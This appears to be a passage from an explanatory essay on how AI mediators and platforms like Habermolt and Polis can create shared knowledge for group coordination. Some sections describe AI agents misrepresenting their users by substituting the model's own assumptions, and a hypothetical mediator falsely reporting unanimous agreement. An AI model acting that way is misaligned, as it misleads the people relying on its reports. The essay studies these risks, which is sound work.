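Suppose 60 of the 100 want to close the high street, 20 want to keep it open and 20 want a Saturday trial. If the predictions are accurate, about three of the five statements should support closure, one should support keeping the street open and one should support the trial. A reader who knows the method can then estimate how common each view is, which a single statement from the Habermas Machine doesn't show.

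The estimate is approximate because the ratings are predictions and the last 20 people are whoever remains, so they may have little in common. A set of statements also does not determine what the group should do. Even if it became common knowledge that most people favour closure, those who want to act together would still need to choose a plan and learn who was ready to carry it out.

### When AI agents deliberate for people

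The Habermas Machine needs people to write, read and vote. Habermolt, a public website, lets AI agents do this for them. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, explain how it works:

1. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views.
2. At intervals the user chooses, the agent looks for open deliberations and joins those where it judges that its notes are sufficient.
3. It writes an opinion for the user, ranks the candidate statements and may add one of its own.
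4. The Schulze method picks the winning statement from all the agents' rankings.
5. The site recalculates the winner whenever an agent joins or a user makes a correction.

Users can inspect and edit everything their agents have written, but they may not know about most of the deliberations their agents join. So all the agents in a deliberation could support a statement that none of their users has read. The users would not even share a belief about what their agents had agreed to, let alone have common knowledge of it.

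A weekly email tells each user about one recent action by their agent, the one that seems most likely to misrepresent them. Suppose instead that each email featured an action at random, and that Rosa's and Tom's agents took part in the same ten deliberations last week, including one about their joint project. If Rosa's email were about the project, there would be only a 10% chance that Tom's was too. Rosa and Tom could both visit the site to read the result, but neither would know that the other had. The winning statement might also have changed between their visits.

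The agents may not represent their users well. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each deliberation were, on a scale where 1 is the closest possible match. Similarity averaged 0.745 for opinions that agents wrote from their notes and 0.649 for those that followed an interview on the topic, though there were only 33 opinions in the second group. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written without such an interview began with the same phrase. Low and colleagues suspect that the language models' own assumptions replaced what the agents knew about their users, although the people who chose to give interviews may also have had more varied views.

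Only eight of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion on the site had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied with what their agents submitted, or may never have looked at it. Someone who sees 50 agents backing a statement therefore can't assume that 50 people have checked it.

Low and colleagues also tested whether a statement could represent everyone and still be specific enough to act on. They compared ten ways of writing one for ten deliberations. Two AI judges estimated how often each user's agent would prefer the result to a simple AI summary, and rated how actionable it was from 1 to 5. The table gives both judges' scores for two of the methods:

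| Method | Preferred to the simple summary | Actionability |
|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's own process | 62%, 93% | 2.2, 1.5 |
| One AI model told to be specific | 26%, 87% | 3.9, 2.9 |

Low and colleagues conclude that the two aims conflict, but the judges disagreed about how much. Asking for specific proposals reduced support greatly according to one judge and slightly according to the other. No users rated the statements, so it is unclear which judge was closer to their views.

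## Platforms that map the opinions of a large public

The Habermas Machine and Habermolt condense many opinions into one text, which shows little about how many people hold each view. Polis, an open-source tool for public consultations, instead shows which opinions people tend to hold together, how common they are and where opposed groups agree. Its users can therefore learn a good deal about one another, but most leave after a few minutes, and the rest of the public may never see the result.

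### How Polis draws a map

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe the method, which has five steps:

1. The organiser asks an open question and writes some opening statements.
2. Participants see one short statement at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements of their own but can't reply to anyone else's.
3. Polis enters the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Agree counts as 1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0. Where someone hasn't voted on a statement, Polis fills the gap with the average of other people's votes on it. It leaves out anyone with fewer than seven votes.
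4. A technique called principal component analysis reduces the table to two dimensions. It finds the combination of statements on which people differ most, then the combination that accounts for most of the remaining differences. These become the axes of a map, on which people who vote alike appear close together.
5. A clustering algorithm tries dividing the people on the map into two, three, four or five groups, and Polis keeps the division that separates them most clearly.

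Filling in missing votes with averages pulls people with few votes towards the centre of the map. To compensate, Polis multiplies each person's distance from the centre by the square root of the ratio of total statements to statements they voted on. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements ends up twice as far from the centre. This assumes the missing votes would have followed the same pattern as the votes cast, which a few votes can't establish.

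The number of groups Polis reports can also mislead. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis conversations and points out that the algorithm always produces at least two groups. Viewers could therefore believe a public is divided when it largely agrees. Polis also starts each calculation from the previous one, so its groups depend partly on the order in which votes arrived. When Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes alone, it differed from the published number in 42 of 112 conversations.

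### Scoring agreement across groups

Polis can rank statements by group-informed consensus, a score that rewards approval from every side, as the bridging rule behind Community Notes does. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that, for each group, Polis adds one to the number of people who agree, adds two to the number who voted, and divides the first figure by the second. It then multiplies the groups' results together. The additions set a group's result at one half when nobody in it has voted, and they stop one or two votes from producing a result of 0 or 1.

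Suppose a town is discussing its high street, and Polis finds a group of 98 people and another of 18, all of whom vote on two statements:

| Statement | Larger group | Smaller group | Agreement overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the street to cars | 94 agree: 95/100 = 0.95 | 3 agree: 4/20 = 0.20 | 84% | 0.19 |
| Close it on Saturdays only | 74 agree: 75/100 = 0.75 | 14 agree: 15/20 = 0.75 | 76% | 0.56 |

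Full closure is more popular overall, but the Saturday plan scores three times as high because both groups accept it.

The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, warns that the score can vary widely with how people are grouped. In the example, a different grouping could reverse the ranking of the two proposals. If the algorithm had split the same 116 people into two groups of 58, with the opponents of full closure spread evenly between them, full closure would have scored about 0.68 and the Saturday plan would have stayed at 0.56. Scores also fall as the number of groups grows. A statement that gets 0.75 from each group scores 0.56 with two groups and 0.42 with three. A high score is therefore good evidence of agreement across a divide only if the groups match a divide that people care about.

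### What participants learn about one another

Organisers can show participants the full map, a simpler display of a few divisive statements and a few widely accepted ones, or nothing. On the full map, participants can click a group to see which statements set it apart and how its members voted. A supporter of full closure could learn that 14 of the 18 people in the other group would accept a Saturday trial. This is the kind of second-order belief that the researchers in Riyadh corrected, and it comes from recorded votes rather than a mediator's wording.

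It is unclear whether people do learn this. In 2021 Small and colleagues knew of no study of how the different displays affect people's behaviour in a conversation. Nobody seems to have tested whether participants can predict the other groups' views more accurately afterwards.

Participants may also overestimate how much the public agrees if they judge it by the statements they vote on. Polis is more likely to show statements that are new, that separate people on the map or that attract agreement. According to Gelauff, if two statements separate people equally well and have ten votes each, one that everybody accepted is 121 times as likely to come up next as one that everybody rejected. A bug switched this weighting off between March 2025 and July 2026.

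Timing is a further obstacle, because people who take part on the first day see the map as it stands then and must return to see the final one. The median participant in Gelauff's data spent about four minutes voting, and only 8.5 per cent demonstrably came back to vote again. Others may have returned to read without voting, which the data would not show. But if Rosa knew only the 8.5 per cent figure, she would have little reason to think that Tom had seen the final result.

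### What language models add

Polis works entirely from votes, so it needs no language model. But few people will read thousands of statements, and language models can sort them into topics, summarise them and draft new ones for people to vote on. Jigsaw, a technology incubator within Google, has built Sensemaking tools that do the sorting and summarising. They take the statements and votes from a Polis conversation and produce a report on what people discussed and where they agreed.

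Talk to the City, a tool from the non-profit AI Objectives Institute, works from free-text comments. A language model picks out the separate points in each comment, and the tool places similar points together on a map. In Japan this approach is known as "broad listening". The engineer Takahiro Anno used it to revise his manifesto when he ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024. He lost, but Tokyo's government later used the approach for its long-term strategy.

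The two kinds of map look alike, but each dot is a person on a Polis map and a point that somebody made on a Talk to the City map. A large cluster on a Talk to the City map therefore shows that a point came up often, perhaps because a few people kept repeating it. Since nobody votes, the map doesn't show whether people who made one point would accept another. If the comments come from social media, their writers may not know that they took part, so they have no particular reason to look at the result.

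When everyone reads the same summary, they also share its mistakes. Suppose 70 per cent of a town supports a new bus lane, and 1,000 residents each read the votes of 20 people picked at random. A typical resident's estimate will be off by about 10 points, but some will guess too high and others too low. If they all read a summary that wrongly puts support at 50 per cent, they will all be wrong in the same direction, and each will expect the others to have read the same figure. Supporters who would act only with a clear majority behind them would all hold back, and nothing in their neighbours' behaviour would reveal the mistake.

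Published vote counts let people check a summary, but someone has to do the checking. The way a summary's material is selected also matters. Gelauff cites a 2024 trial in which Venkat showed a nationally representative sample a summary from Polis and others from rival algorithms. People felt better represented by one based on social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences. However, a summary can make people feel represented without accurately describing what others think, and accuracy matters more for coordination.

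### Uber in Taiwan

The best-known Polis conversation took place in 2015, when the vTaiwan project asked how Taiwan should regulate Uber. Volunteer programmers had set up vTaiwan at the government's invitation. The organisers invited taxi drivers and Uber drivers and advertised on Facebook to reach a varied public. According to Small and colleagues, close to 2,000 people took part, and about 100 of them submitted nearly 200 statements. After the moderators removed unclear, irrelevant and repetitive statements, and Polis dropped people with fewer than seven votes, 98 statements and 1,238 people remained.

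The map showed one group for Uber and one against it. The groups disagreed about whether Uber was regulated enough and whether its drivers were safer, but both wanted fair rules, liability insurance and safe rides. Wording affected agreement, since Uber's opponents tended to reject the statement that taxi drivers have bad manners but accepted that taxi services could improve. A taxi driver could learn from these results that Uber's supporters also wanted insurance, which might never have come up in an argument about banning Uber.

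The map's first axis captured 22 per cent of the variation in people's votes and its second 6 per cent, so the map leaves out nearly three-quarters of the variation. It also omits any statements the moderators removed. Such removals are common on Polis. In Gelauff's data, organisers rejected about 45 per cent of the statements that participants submitted, and the people who wrote them weren't told.

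vTaiwan did not stop at the map. Its process took the results into face-to-face talks and then into lawmaking, and Small and colleagues, who include Polis's developers, described Taiwan in 2021 as the most consequential use of Polis in government decisions. Face-to-face talks can also make a finding common knowledge among the parties, whereas the map alone leaves each of them guessing who has looked.

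### Bowling Green

Warren County, Kentucky, which includes Bowling Green, expects its population to grow from roughly 143,000 to 233,000 by 2050. From 14 February to 17 March 2025, the county used Polis to ask people what they wanted to see there over the next 25 years. Nearly 8,000 people posted 3,940 ideas and cast more than a million votes, according to Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8,000 residents’ ideas*. Jigsaw's tools then sorted the ideas into 12 topics and about 70 subtopics for a public web report. The project team estimated that this saved 28 days of work.

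The consultation was open to the whole county, and the 8,000 people who took part were about 6 per cent of its population. Accounts of the project often give turnout as a tenth of Bowling Green's residents, which leaves out the rest of the county. The average participant voted on about 125 ideas, only 3 per cent of the total.

More than half of the ideas won agreement from at least 80 per cent of those who voted on them. Doug Gorman, the county's head of government, contrasted this with ordinary meetings, telling PBS that a town hall on a new proposal might draw 23 people, 20 of them unhappy. If officials and residents judge opinion by such meetings, a broad consultation could correct their beliefs about each other. But participants could agree with every idea they liked, without having to choose between a new park and lower taxes. Small and colleagues acknowledge that Polis is poor at setting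 priorities. Eighty per cent agreement on each of 2,000 ideas does not show which ones people would pay for.

In later surveys, 83 per cent of participants expected the exercise to produce a better plan, and 96 per cent of local leaders thought the report made it easier to represent their community. Neither figure measures whether residents had learned what their neighbours wanted. Residents who had not taken part could read the web report or local newspaper coverage, but there seems to be no count of how many did.

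MIT Technology Review's *A small US city experiments with AI* (2025) argued that the real test was whether the government would act. The county did ask the federal government for money towards riverfront redevelopment, which had over 80 per cent support. BG 2050's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026), presented to the county's governing body on 30 April, includes the riverfront in one of its nine priorities. Eight groups of volunteers combined the public's votes with their own ideas to write recommendations, which consultants then merged into the nine priorities. This makes it hard to tell how much the votes changed the plan.

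### A national conversation

Jigsaw next worked with the Napolitan Institute, a US polling organisation, on We the People, a series of conversations for the 250th anniversary of American independence. In the first, in autumn 2025, over 2,400 people, at least five from each congressional district, discussed freedom and equality. The pollster Scott Rasmussen says in PBS's *What Could BG Be Goes Nationwide* that the organisers selected people at random and balanced the sample by age, race, party and education. This makes the results more representative of the country than those of a consultation open to anyone. According to the Napolitan Institute (2025), participants spent a total of 2,700 hours on it, an average of just over an hour each, compared with four minutes for the median Polis user. The organisers planned another conversation for early 2026 and a final declaration for July.

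Participants wrote in their own words, responded to one another and voted on propositions that an AI system had drafted from their answers. Power 107's *AI polling* quotes one proposition, "The law should apply to everyone in the same way". Like the vaguest group statements, it could win support from people with very different policies in mind.

Unlike the other cases, this one produced some evidence of what participants believed about each other, though only from self-reports. Jigsaw's *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI* reports that nearly 80 per cent felt they better understood other people's points of view. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *What Do Freedom & Equality Mean to Americans Today?* reports that the share who felt "heard by other Americans" rose from 40 to 68 per cent. This second-order belief may be mistaken, because although the other participants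 had read some of what each person wrote, nearly all other Americans had read none of it.

### Fifty uses in 22 countries

These projects are part of a wider trend. The OECD's 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation*, covers 50 uses of AI in 22 countries and sorts them into nine types. Bertelsmann Stiftung, the German foundation that worked on the review, gives examples in *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026). In Cambridge, England, an AI tool roughly halved the time needed to analyse responses to a consultation. In Finland, over 18,000 people took part in a national Polis conversation in 2024.

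The most common uses of AI are analysing what people have written, answering their questions through chatbots, and translation. All three can help a government and its citizens understand each other, but they do less to help citizens understand one another unless officials publish the analysis and people read it. The OECD lists better communication with the wider public among AI's possible benefits. But the Bertelsmann Stiftung judges success mainly by whether governments listen better, which could happen without residents learning each other's views.

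### Telling people who took no part

Experiments on citizens' assemblies give the best indication of how a published result affects people who didn't take part. An assembly is a small group, usually picked by lot, that studies an issue for several days and then reports its conclusions.

Learning only the results of an assembly's deliberations can change people's opinions. *Are voters influenced by the results of a consensus conference?* (Sloman, Kupor and Yokum, 2021) reports five studies in which 1,359 Americans learned how an assembly's opinions had shifted, but not why. In the first study, participants' support for government savings accounts for newborns fell from 70 to 47 per cent after they learned that support within the assembly had fallen from 43 to 13 per cent. Opinion also shifted on the minimum wage and immigration, but not on foreign aid. The same 99 people answered before and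 after, only minutes apart, so some may have guessed what the researchers expected. Later studies avoided this by comparing separate groups, and overall opinion shifted on several policies but not all. Sloman and colleagues also cite an experiment by Ingham and Levin in which hearing about an assembly's view had much the same effect as hearing about a party's, so readers may treat both simply as cues from a group they trust.

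Reading a full statement can add to people's knowledge. Panels of voters in Oregon have studied ballot measures for four or five days and written a one-page guide for the state's official voters' pamphlet. *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?* (Ársælsson and Gastil, 2025) pooled 13 experiments on such guides in Oregon and four other states, with 10,872 voters. Reading a guide made people's factual beliefs about the measure modestly more accurate. The gains were similar across most groups, though slightly smaller for ethnic minorities and some income brackets.

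News coverage of a citizens' jury may inform people less well than the jury's own statement. In Finland, Leino, Jäske and Setälä gave some adults in Lapland a jury's full statement on forest policy and others a news story about it, which concentrated on three controversial proposals. The University of Turku's *Citizens’ Jury Statement Increased Readers’ Knowledge of the Issue* reports that the statement increased knowledge without changing attitudes. The story did not increase readers' knowledge overall. It reinforced some false beliefs and left readers less satisfied with how the region manages its forests. Far more people see news stories than official statements, so most of the public could get the less accurate version.

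These experiments measured what people thought about policies, not what they thought other people knew. A voter who finds the guide in Oregon's pamphlet has good reason to think other voters have received it too, which makes it something like a public event. But the experiments tested people who read the guide on their own. Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Prosocial Media*, note that everyone in a population can privately change their mind without having a public forum in which to say so. Publishing an assembly's report could have this effect if readers never learned how others had responded.

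An assembly's conclusion can also mislead people who take it for their neighbours' current opinion. After days of briefings, 13 per cent of Sloman's assembly supported the savings accounts, but 70 per cent of the people in the first study supported them before they heard the assembly's result. A Polis map does record what people think now, though they have usually given the question very little thought.

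### Who takes part and who decides

Most opinion maps cover only those who chose to take part. Suppose half of a town's 100,000 residents support a plan, and 10 per cent of supporters but only 5 per cent of opponents vote on it. The map will show 5,000 people for the plan and 2,500 against, or 67 per cent support. More publicity won't help if it brings in both sides at the same uneven rates. If the plan needs the cooperation of 60 per cent of the town, people who trust the map will go ahead with it, and it will fail.

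Selecting people by lot reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because those selected can decline. *The Good Council* (Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues, 2025) compares members of an Austrian assembly on wealth inequality with volunteers who were not selected and with a sample of the population, and reports that people willing to take part differed politically from the rest. Outsiders seem to care about such differences. Germann's *Mini-publics, lack of representativeness and legitimacy beliefs* describes an experiment with 1,308 people in which involving an assembly made a decision seem considerably more legitimate, but even minor biases in its membership mattered.

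People also care whether anyone acts on the result. Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) found in *Scaling Up?* that, in Ireland, an assembly's gain in legitimacy largely disappeared when politicians ignored its recommendations. Residents who have seen one consultation change nothing may take the next one less seriously, and may expect their neighbours to do the same. Even an accurate, widely read map could then give nobody a reason to act.

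A map of self-selected participants' opinions can still be useful to those participants. If 5,000 of them are each willing to help restore the riverfront as long as 2,000 others do, it doesn't matter what the rest of the town thinks. But they couldn't tell from anonymous "agree" votes on restoring it how many others would turn up.

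## What to publish, what to keep private, and how to test the result

An AI mediator can publish the rule it follows and the overall result while keeping individual messages private. Publishing helps because people often know too little about one another to act together. Individual messages may need to stay private because some plans work only if each person gets a different message, and many people won't say what they think if others can trace it to them.

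### Private instructions under a public rule

Suppose Ann and Ben both want the best pitch for a market stall on Saturday. Each can insist on having it or give way. If both give way, they share it, but if both insist, they quarrel and neither sells anything.

| | Ben gives way | Ben insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann gives way** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Ann insists** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this situation chicken. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) uses these payoffs to show what a mediator can achieve with private messages.

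Without a mediator, the game has three equilibria, in which neither person can gain by changing only their own behaviour. Ann can insist while Ben gives way, Ben can insist while Ann gives way, or each can give way with probability two thirds. In the third equilibrium, giving way and insisting have the same expected value, since 6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 and 7 × 2/3 both equal 4⅔.

A public signal can only help Ann and Ben choose among these equilibria. If they toss a coin for the pitch, each gets 4.5 on average. No public signal can give both of them more than 4⅔, because their payoffs add up to 9 in the equilibria where one insists and the other gives way, and to 9⅓ in the one where each chooses independently at random.

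Suppose a mediator shuffles three cards. On one, both people give way. On another, only Ann insists, and on the third, only Ben insists. The mediator draws a card and privately tells each person only their own part. If Ann's part is to insist, she knows Ben's is to give way, so insisting gets her 7 instead of 6. If her part is to give way, Ben is equally likely to insist or to give way, so giving way gets her 4 on average and insisting only 3.5. Each therefore does best to follow the card if the other does, and each gets 5 on average. The mediator could raise this to 5.25 by drawing the card on which both give way half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time.

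The plan would fail if the mediator showed Ann and Ben the card. If they saw that both were supposed to give way, each would insist, hoping for 7. But they need to know how the mediator draws the cards, because otherwise Ann couldn't work out how likely Ben was to insist. Aumann's model makes the rule for drawing cards common knowledge, but not the messages.

Secrecy helps here because Ann's and Ben's interests partly conflict. In the joining game, neither person would want to back out after seeing the other's message. A mediator that allocates scarce places or times may therefore have good reason to keep its instructions private, while one that reports support for a joint project may not. Even in the market, the mediator could publish each card after trading ended, so people could check over many Saturdays whether it was following its rule.

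### Relying too much on a public signal

*Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) gives a different reason for caution. People may put too much weight on a public signal because they know others will use it. Suppose several forecasters estimate how many people will visit the high street on its first Saturday without cars. Each wants to be accurate, but also closer to the other forecasts than rivals are. The rivals lose whatever one forecaster gains from being closer, so only accuracy matters to the group as a whole.

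Each forecaster has some private information and also sees a public estimate. The precision of each source is one divided by the variance of its error. If the public estimate has precision α and the private information has precision β, the most accurate forecast gives the public estimate a weight of α/(α + β). A forecaster who puts weight *r* on being close to the others, and 1 − *r* on accuracy, gives it more:

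weight on the public estimate = α / (α + (1 − *r*)β)

The extra weight comes from beliefs about other people's beliefs. Suppose Ann's private information and the public estimate are equally precise. In her own best guess, she gives her private information a weight of 1/2. When she guesses the others' average guess, she gives it only 1/4, because they have not seen it. When she guesses what they think the average guess is, she gives it 1/8. Each further step brings her closer to relying on the public estimate alone.

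The table shows the effect when *r* is 0.75. The last column gives the average squared error, relative to having no public estimate.

| Precision of the public estimate, relative to private information | Most accurate weight | Weight forecasters give it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No public estimate | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| One eighth | 0.11 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| One half | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
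| Equal | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Twice | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.41 |

A very poor public estimate makes the forecasts a third worse, even though every forecaster is rational and knows how poor it is. Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, showed that the model mostly supports openness, although many readers had taken this result as a warning against it, especially for central banks. Making the public estimate more precise can do harm only if *r* is above one half and the variance of the estimate's error is more than eight times that of the private information. The threshold is eight when *r* = 0.75 and higher for every other value of *r*. If the two sources are equally precise, publishing is always better than not publishing. Central banks spend far more on forecasting than any one firm does, so Svensson thought it very unlikely that their estimates would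 be bad enough to do harm.

Morris, Shin and Tong (2006), in a reply with the same title, accepted these conclusions but pointed out that the standard for publishing can still be high. Publishing is better than silence only if the public estimate's precision is more than (2*r* − 1) times that of the private information, or 0.9 times when *r* is 0.95.

They also considered an example in which a central bank can publish either its best estimate, which contains an error that private forecasters also make, or a less precise estimate with independent errors. If the shared error strongly affects the bank's information, publishing the less precise estimate gives a lower average squared error, 0.35 against 0.39. In the version Svensson preferred, the bank is less exposed to the shared error, and publishing the best estimate does better, with an average squared error of 0.20.

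Shared errors are a realistic concern for AI mediators. If most members of a group have consulted the same assistant about a project, a mediator that summarises their opinions may repeat the assistant's mistakes. Its statement would then look to members like new support for something they had learned from one source.

Morris and Shin's argument also depends on the assumption that the group gains nothing when its members' choices are close together. Hellwig studied firms that set prices with different information and found that public announcements always improved welfare, because they brought prices closer together. People in the joining game also gain by matching each other's choices, so a public signal is more useful there than in the forecasting model. But the forecasting model gives a reason to collect people's opinions before publishing anything, because, as Morris and Shin note, people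 have less incentive to gather their own information when a public signal dominates their decisions.

### Keeping disagreements off the record

People sometimes avoid common knowledge on purpose. According to the Association for Psychological Science, Steven Pinker argues that they may do this to protect their relationships. This is why the man who invited a colleague to see the view from his balcony hinted.

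Indirect speech serves the same purpose in less intimate situations. *Communication and deniability* gives the example "Handsome armour. Not a scratch on it." The speaker insinuates that the wearer has never fought, but can claim to have been admiring the armour. *The alignment model of indirect communication* (2025) points out that conflicting opinions can damage a relationship, and that speakers consider this risk when choosing their words.

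Suppose Ben thinks that Cal, who runs the shop next door, has a foolish plan for the high street. Cal may suspect this, but as long as Ben hasn't said so, neither has to do anything about it. If a mediator published everyone's opinion by name, Cal would know what Ben thought, Ben would know that Cal knew, and they might have to argue. The group needs to know that some shopkeepers oppose the plan, but usually not which ones. If the plan can't go ahead without Ben, the mediator could ask his permission to name him.

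A count without names protects people less in small groups. If five people vote five to nil, everyone's vote is public. If the result is four to one, the dissenter knows how all the others voted, and each of the others can narrow the dissenter down to four people. The mediator could announce only whether support reached a level set in advance, such as four out of five. This would hide whether anyone dissented, but the announcement wouldn't be enough for a project that needs all five.

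### People who hide their views for safety

The economist Timur Kuran studied people who risk more than an awkward conversation by saying what they think. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes his definitions. A private preference is what a person would express without social pressure, and a public preference is what they convey to others. Preference falsification means choosing a public preference that differs from the private one.

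*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) uses this idea to explain why some revolutions surprise everyone. People who dislike a government tend to hide their wish for change while the opposition looks weak, so the government appears secure. A minor event that makes the opposition look slightly stronger can then cause the government's support to collapse.

For example, suppose ten people privately want a new mayor. Ann will say so whatever the others do. Ben and Cal will each speak out once two others have, the fourth person once three have, the fifth once four have, and so on. Ann speaks, nobody follows, and the mayor seems to have one critic. If Ben becomes slightly bolder and needs only one other person to have spoken, he joins Ann. Cal then follows, then the fourth person, until all ten have spoken out, although nobody's opinion of the mayor has changed.

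Preference falsification can cause pluralistic ignorance, because people who hear only insincere opinions will misjudge what others think. But people may also hide an opinion they know most others share, if the authorities punish those who express it. Telling them that they are in the majority does not remove the risk of punishment.

The Hindu points out that preference falsification is why secret ballots can produce surprising results. An AI mediator that collects opinions privately can have the same effect, but only if people believe it will keep their answers secret. If the operator stores names with answers, the people whom participants fear could use those records, a danger that an ordinary secret ballot avoids.

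An accurate count can also do harm. Suppose most residents of a town resent a minority but say nothing, because each thinks the others would disapprove. If a mediator published the true figure, the residents might start to act on their resentment. The operator can't safely suppress bad results, since people would soon learn what a missing result meant. It would be better to decide beforehand which questions to ask.

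### A design for one session

The procedure proposed below is based on these arguments and is meant to let the 100 employees find out whether they can end their weekly meeting. They need 50 signatures on a petition, but anyone who signs one that fails will annoy the manager. Nobody seems to have tested the procedure as a whole.

1. The staff association, which runs the mediator, announces what it will ask, how it will count the answers and when it will publish them. It promises to publish the result whatever it is. Otherwise, employees might suspect it of publishing only the results it likes.
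2. Each employee privately answers two questions: whether they want to end the meeting, and whether they would sign a petition if at least 49 others did. The association doesn't store names with the answers. This gives people less reason to falsify their preferences, and it collects their opinions before a public figure can influence them.
3. The mediator sends everyone the same statement: "Of 100 employees, 90 answered. 76 want to end the meeting and 14 want to keep it. 64 would sign a petition if at least 49 others did." Identical wording means that nobody gets a version tailored to their own opinion, and the counts keep people from mistaking a narrow majority for a large one, or the reverse.
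4. The statement includes a list of the people who are receiving it, but not their answers. Without the list, a reader might wonder whether it had gone only to known opponents of the meeting.
5. Readers confirm that they have seen the statement, and everyone can see how many have done so by a fixed deadline. This prevents people from relying on colleagues who never opened it.
6. Anyone can challenge the statement before the petition opens, and the association sends any correction to the same 100 people. This reduces the risk that the group will act on an error, or that different people will rely on different versions.

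The number of confirmations can greatly affect how sure a willing signer is that enough others have read the statement. If 90 people have confirmed, at least 54 of the 64 willing signers must have read it, even if all ten people who haven't confirmed are willing signers. If 80 have confirmed, a willing signer who has read the statement can be about 82 per cent sure that at least 49 other willing signers have too. If only 70 have confirmed, the chance is about 2 per cent. Both percentages assume that willing signers are as likely to read the statement as anyone else.

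Employees may still wonder whether their colleagues have seen the number of confirmations. The association shouldn't ask people to confirm that they have seen it, because further confirmations could give them new reasons to hold back, as the automatic replies did in the electronic mail game. With a single round, a clear deadline, and a target well below the number of willing people, the plan can work even if some doubt remains.

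The association could also reduce the risk of signing by collecting signatures in secret, giving them to the manager only if there were at least 50, and otherwise destroying them. Nobody would then suffer for signing a petition that failed, so employees would need little confidence in one another. As with the market stalls, the rule would be public while individual messages stayed private. Employees would still have to trust the association to destroy the signatures. The method also works only for acts that someone can hold back until enough people have committed, so it can't help people who have to turn up at a riverbank or walk out on strike.

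Collecting signatures, rather than promises to sign, would also solve a problem with the second question. Unlike the players in the joining game, an employee who wants the meeting to end but would prefer others to take the risk has a reason to say she will sign and then not do it.

Correcting the employees' statement requires more than checking the arithmetic, because the counts could be correct while an accompanying summary left out why the 14 employees want to keep the meeting. *A Framework for AI-Supported Mediation in Community-based Online Collaboration* (Cho, Zachry and McDonald, 2025) reports interviews with 14 Wikipedia editors, who each read a dispute, summarised it themselves and then reviewed an AI summary. The interviews produced 13 elements that editors considered important for understanding a discussion, such as rule violations and evaluations of sources. The editors said the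 AI summaries often missed the elements specific to their community. The 14 employees are the best placed to notice if their reasons are missing, so the deadline should give them time to object.

### If the mediator reports false agreement

Suppose Rosa's project now needs five people, with the same payoffs as before. The mediator announces that all five are ready to join, but Dee has refused. If the other four believe the announcement, they will join and get nothing, instead of the 6 each would have had by staying out. A false private message to Rosa would have made only her lose 6, but the public announcement leads to a total loss of 24 because each of the four trusts it and expects the others to trust it too.

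Dee can expose this mistake, since she knows she refused. False figures in a large group are harder to catch. If the mediator told the 100 employees that 64 were ready to sign when only 30 were, no employee could tell from her own answer that the number was wrong. The false figure might even persuade enough people to sign for the petition to succeed, and then nobody would have reason to suspect the mediator.

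One safeguard is to give each participant a secret random code and publish each answer next to its code. Each person could check their own answer, and anyone could add up the total. But an employee could also use her code to prove to her manager how she had answered, so the manager could demand to see it. The mediator could also invent codes for people who never answered. An independent auditor could check the total without giving out codes, but employees would then have to trust the auditor.

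If the group discovered that a report was false, the damage would last. The mediator's error might become common knowledge, and even its accurate statements might no longer bring people together. This is a reason to admit uncertainty from the start. If the mediator has inferred 20 of the 64 commitments from vague comments, its statement should count only 44 and describe the other 20 as unclear.

### When AI agents check what they all know

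Some AI agents may soon check for common knowledge among themselves. Song, Hu, Li and Lee propose a way to do this in *Who Knows Who Knows?*, a short paper in the proceedings of a January workshop, *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026). In their planned experiment, agents built on language models explore a grid, work out the colour of a key and must unlock a door at the same moment. They write all their messages in a transcript that every agent can see. They may try the door once they meet three conditions:

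- They agree about the colour, and about what the others believe.
- They have acknowledged this to one another, with messages such as "I know that you know."
- None of them has changed its mind about the colour for at least three turns.

The paper proposes comparing agents that talk freely, agents told to state their own beliefs, and agents told to state and acknowledge what the others believe. It predicts that the last group will do best, with at least 90 per cent agreement, but reports no results.

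Counting acknowledgements would give weak evidence of common knowledge, since agents may write "I know that you know" just because they were instructed to. The shared transcript may matter more. If every agent has to read all of it before acting, and every agent knows that the others do too, the transcript works like an announcement to everyone in a room. Otherwise, agents may miss messages, as they did in Paliskara and colleagues' group orders.

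Even if the agents succeed, their users might know very little. Suppose Rosa's and Tom's agents establish common knowledge between them that the project is good, and Rosa's agent tells her so. She knows that Tom reads only about half of his agent's messages, so she puts the chance that he has read this one at 0.5. That is below the 0.6 she needs to join, so she stays out. The agents' common knowledge doesn't help her unless she also learns that Tom has read the message and expects her to have read it.

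Rosa and Tom could avoid the problem by letting their agents decide whether to join. For anything people have to do in person, the agents would need to report both what their users had seen and what the agents had established. The researchers say they want to study unreliable communication next, and how people respond to groups of agents that already share such awareness.

### A proposed test of publicity

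Existing studies rarely separate the effect of an AI-written statement from the effect of knowing that others have read it. The experiment proposed below would do so, but nobody seems to have run it.

Researchers would recruit groups of five people with differing political views. Each group would use an AI mediator to agree on a description of a joint project, and the experiment would continue with groups in which all five privately endorsed the text. The researchers would then randomly assign each group to one of three versions:

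| Version | What each person receives |
|---|---|
| Private | The statement, with no information about the others' opinions |
| Private with endorsements | The same statement and a true message that the other four endorsed it, with no information about whether they received the same message |
| Public | The same statement and endorsements, on a screen that all five can see one another watching |

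All the groups should be on the same kind of video call, with private messages going to individual screens. Otherwise, people in the public version might behave differently simply because they could see one another's faces.

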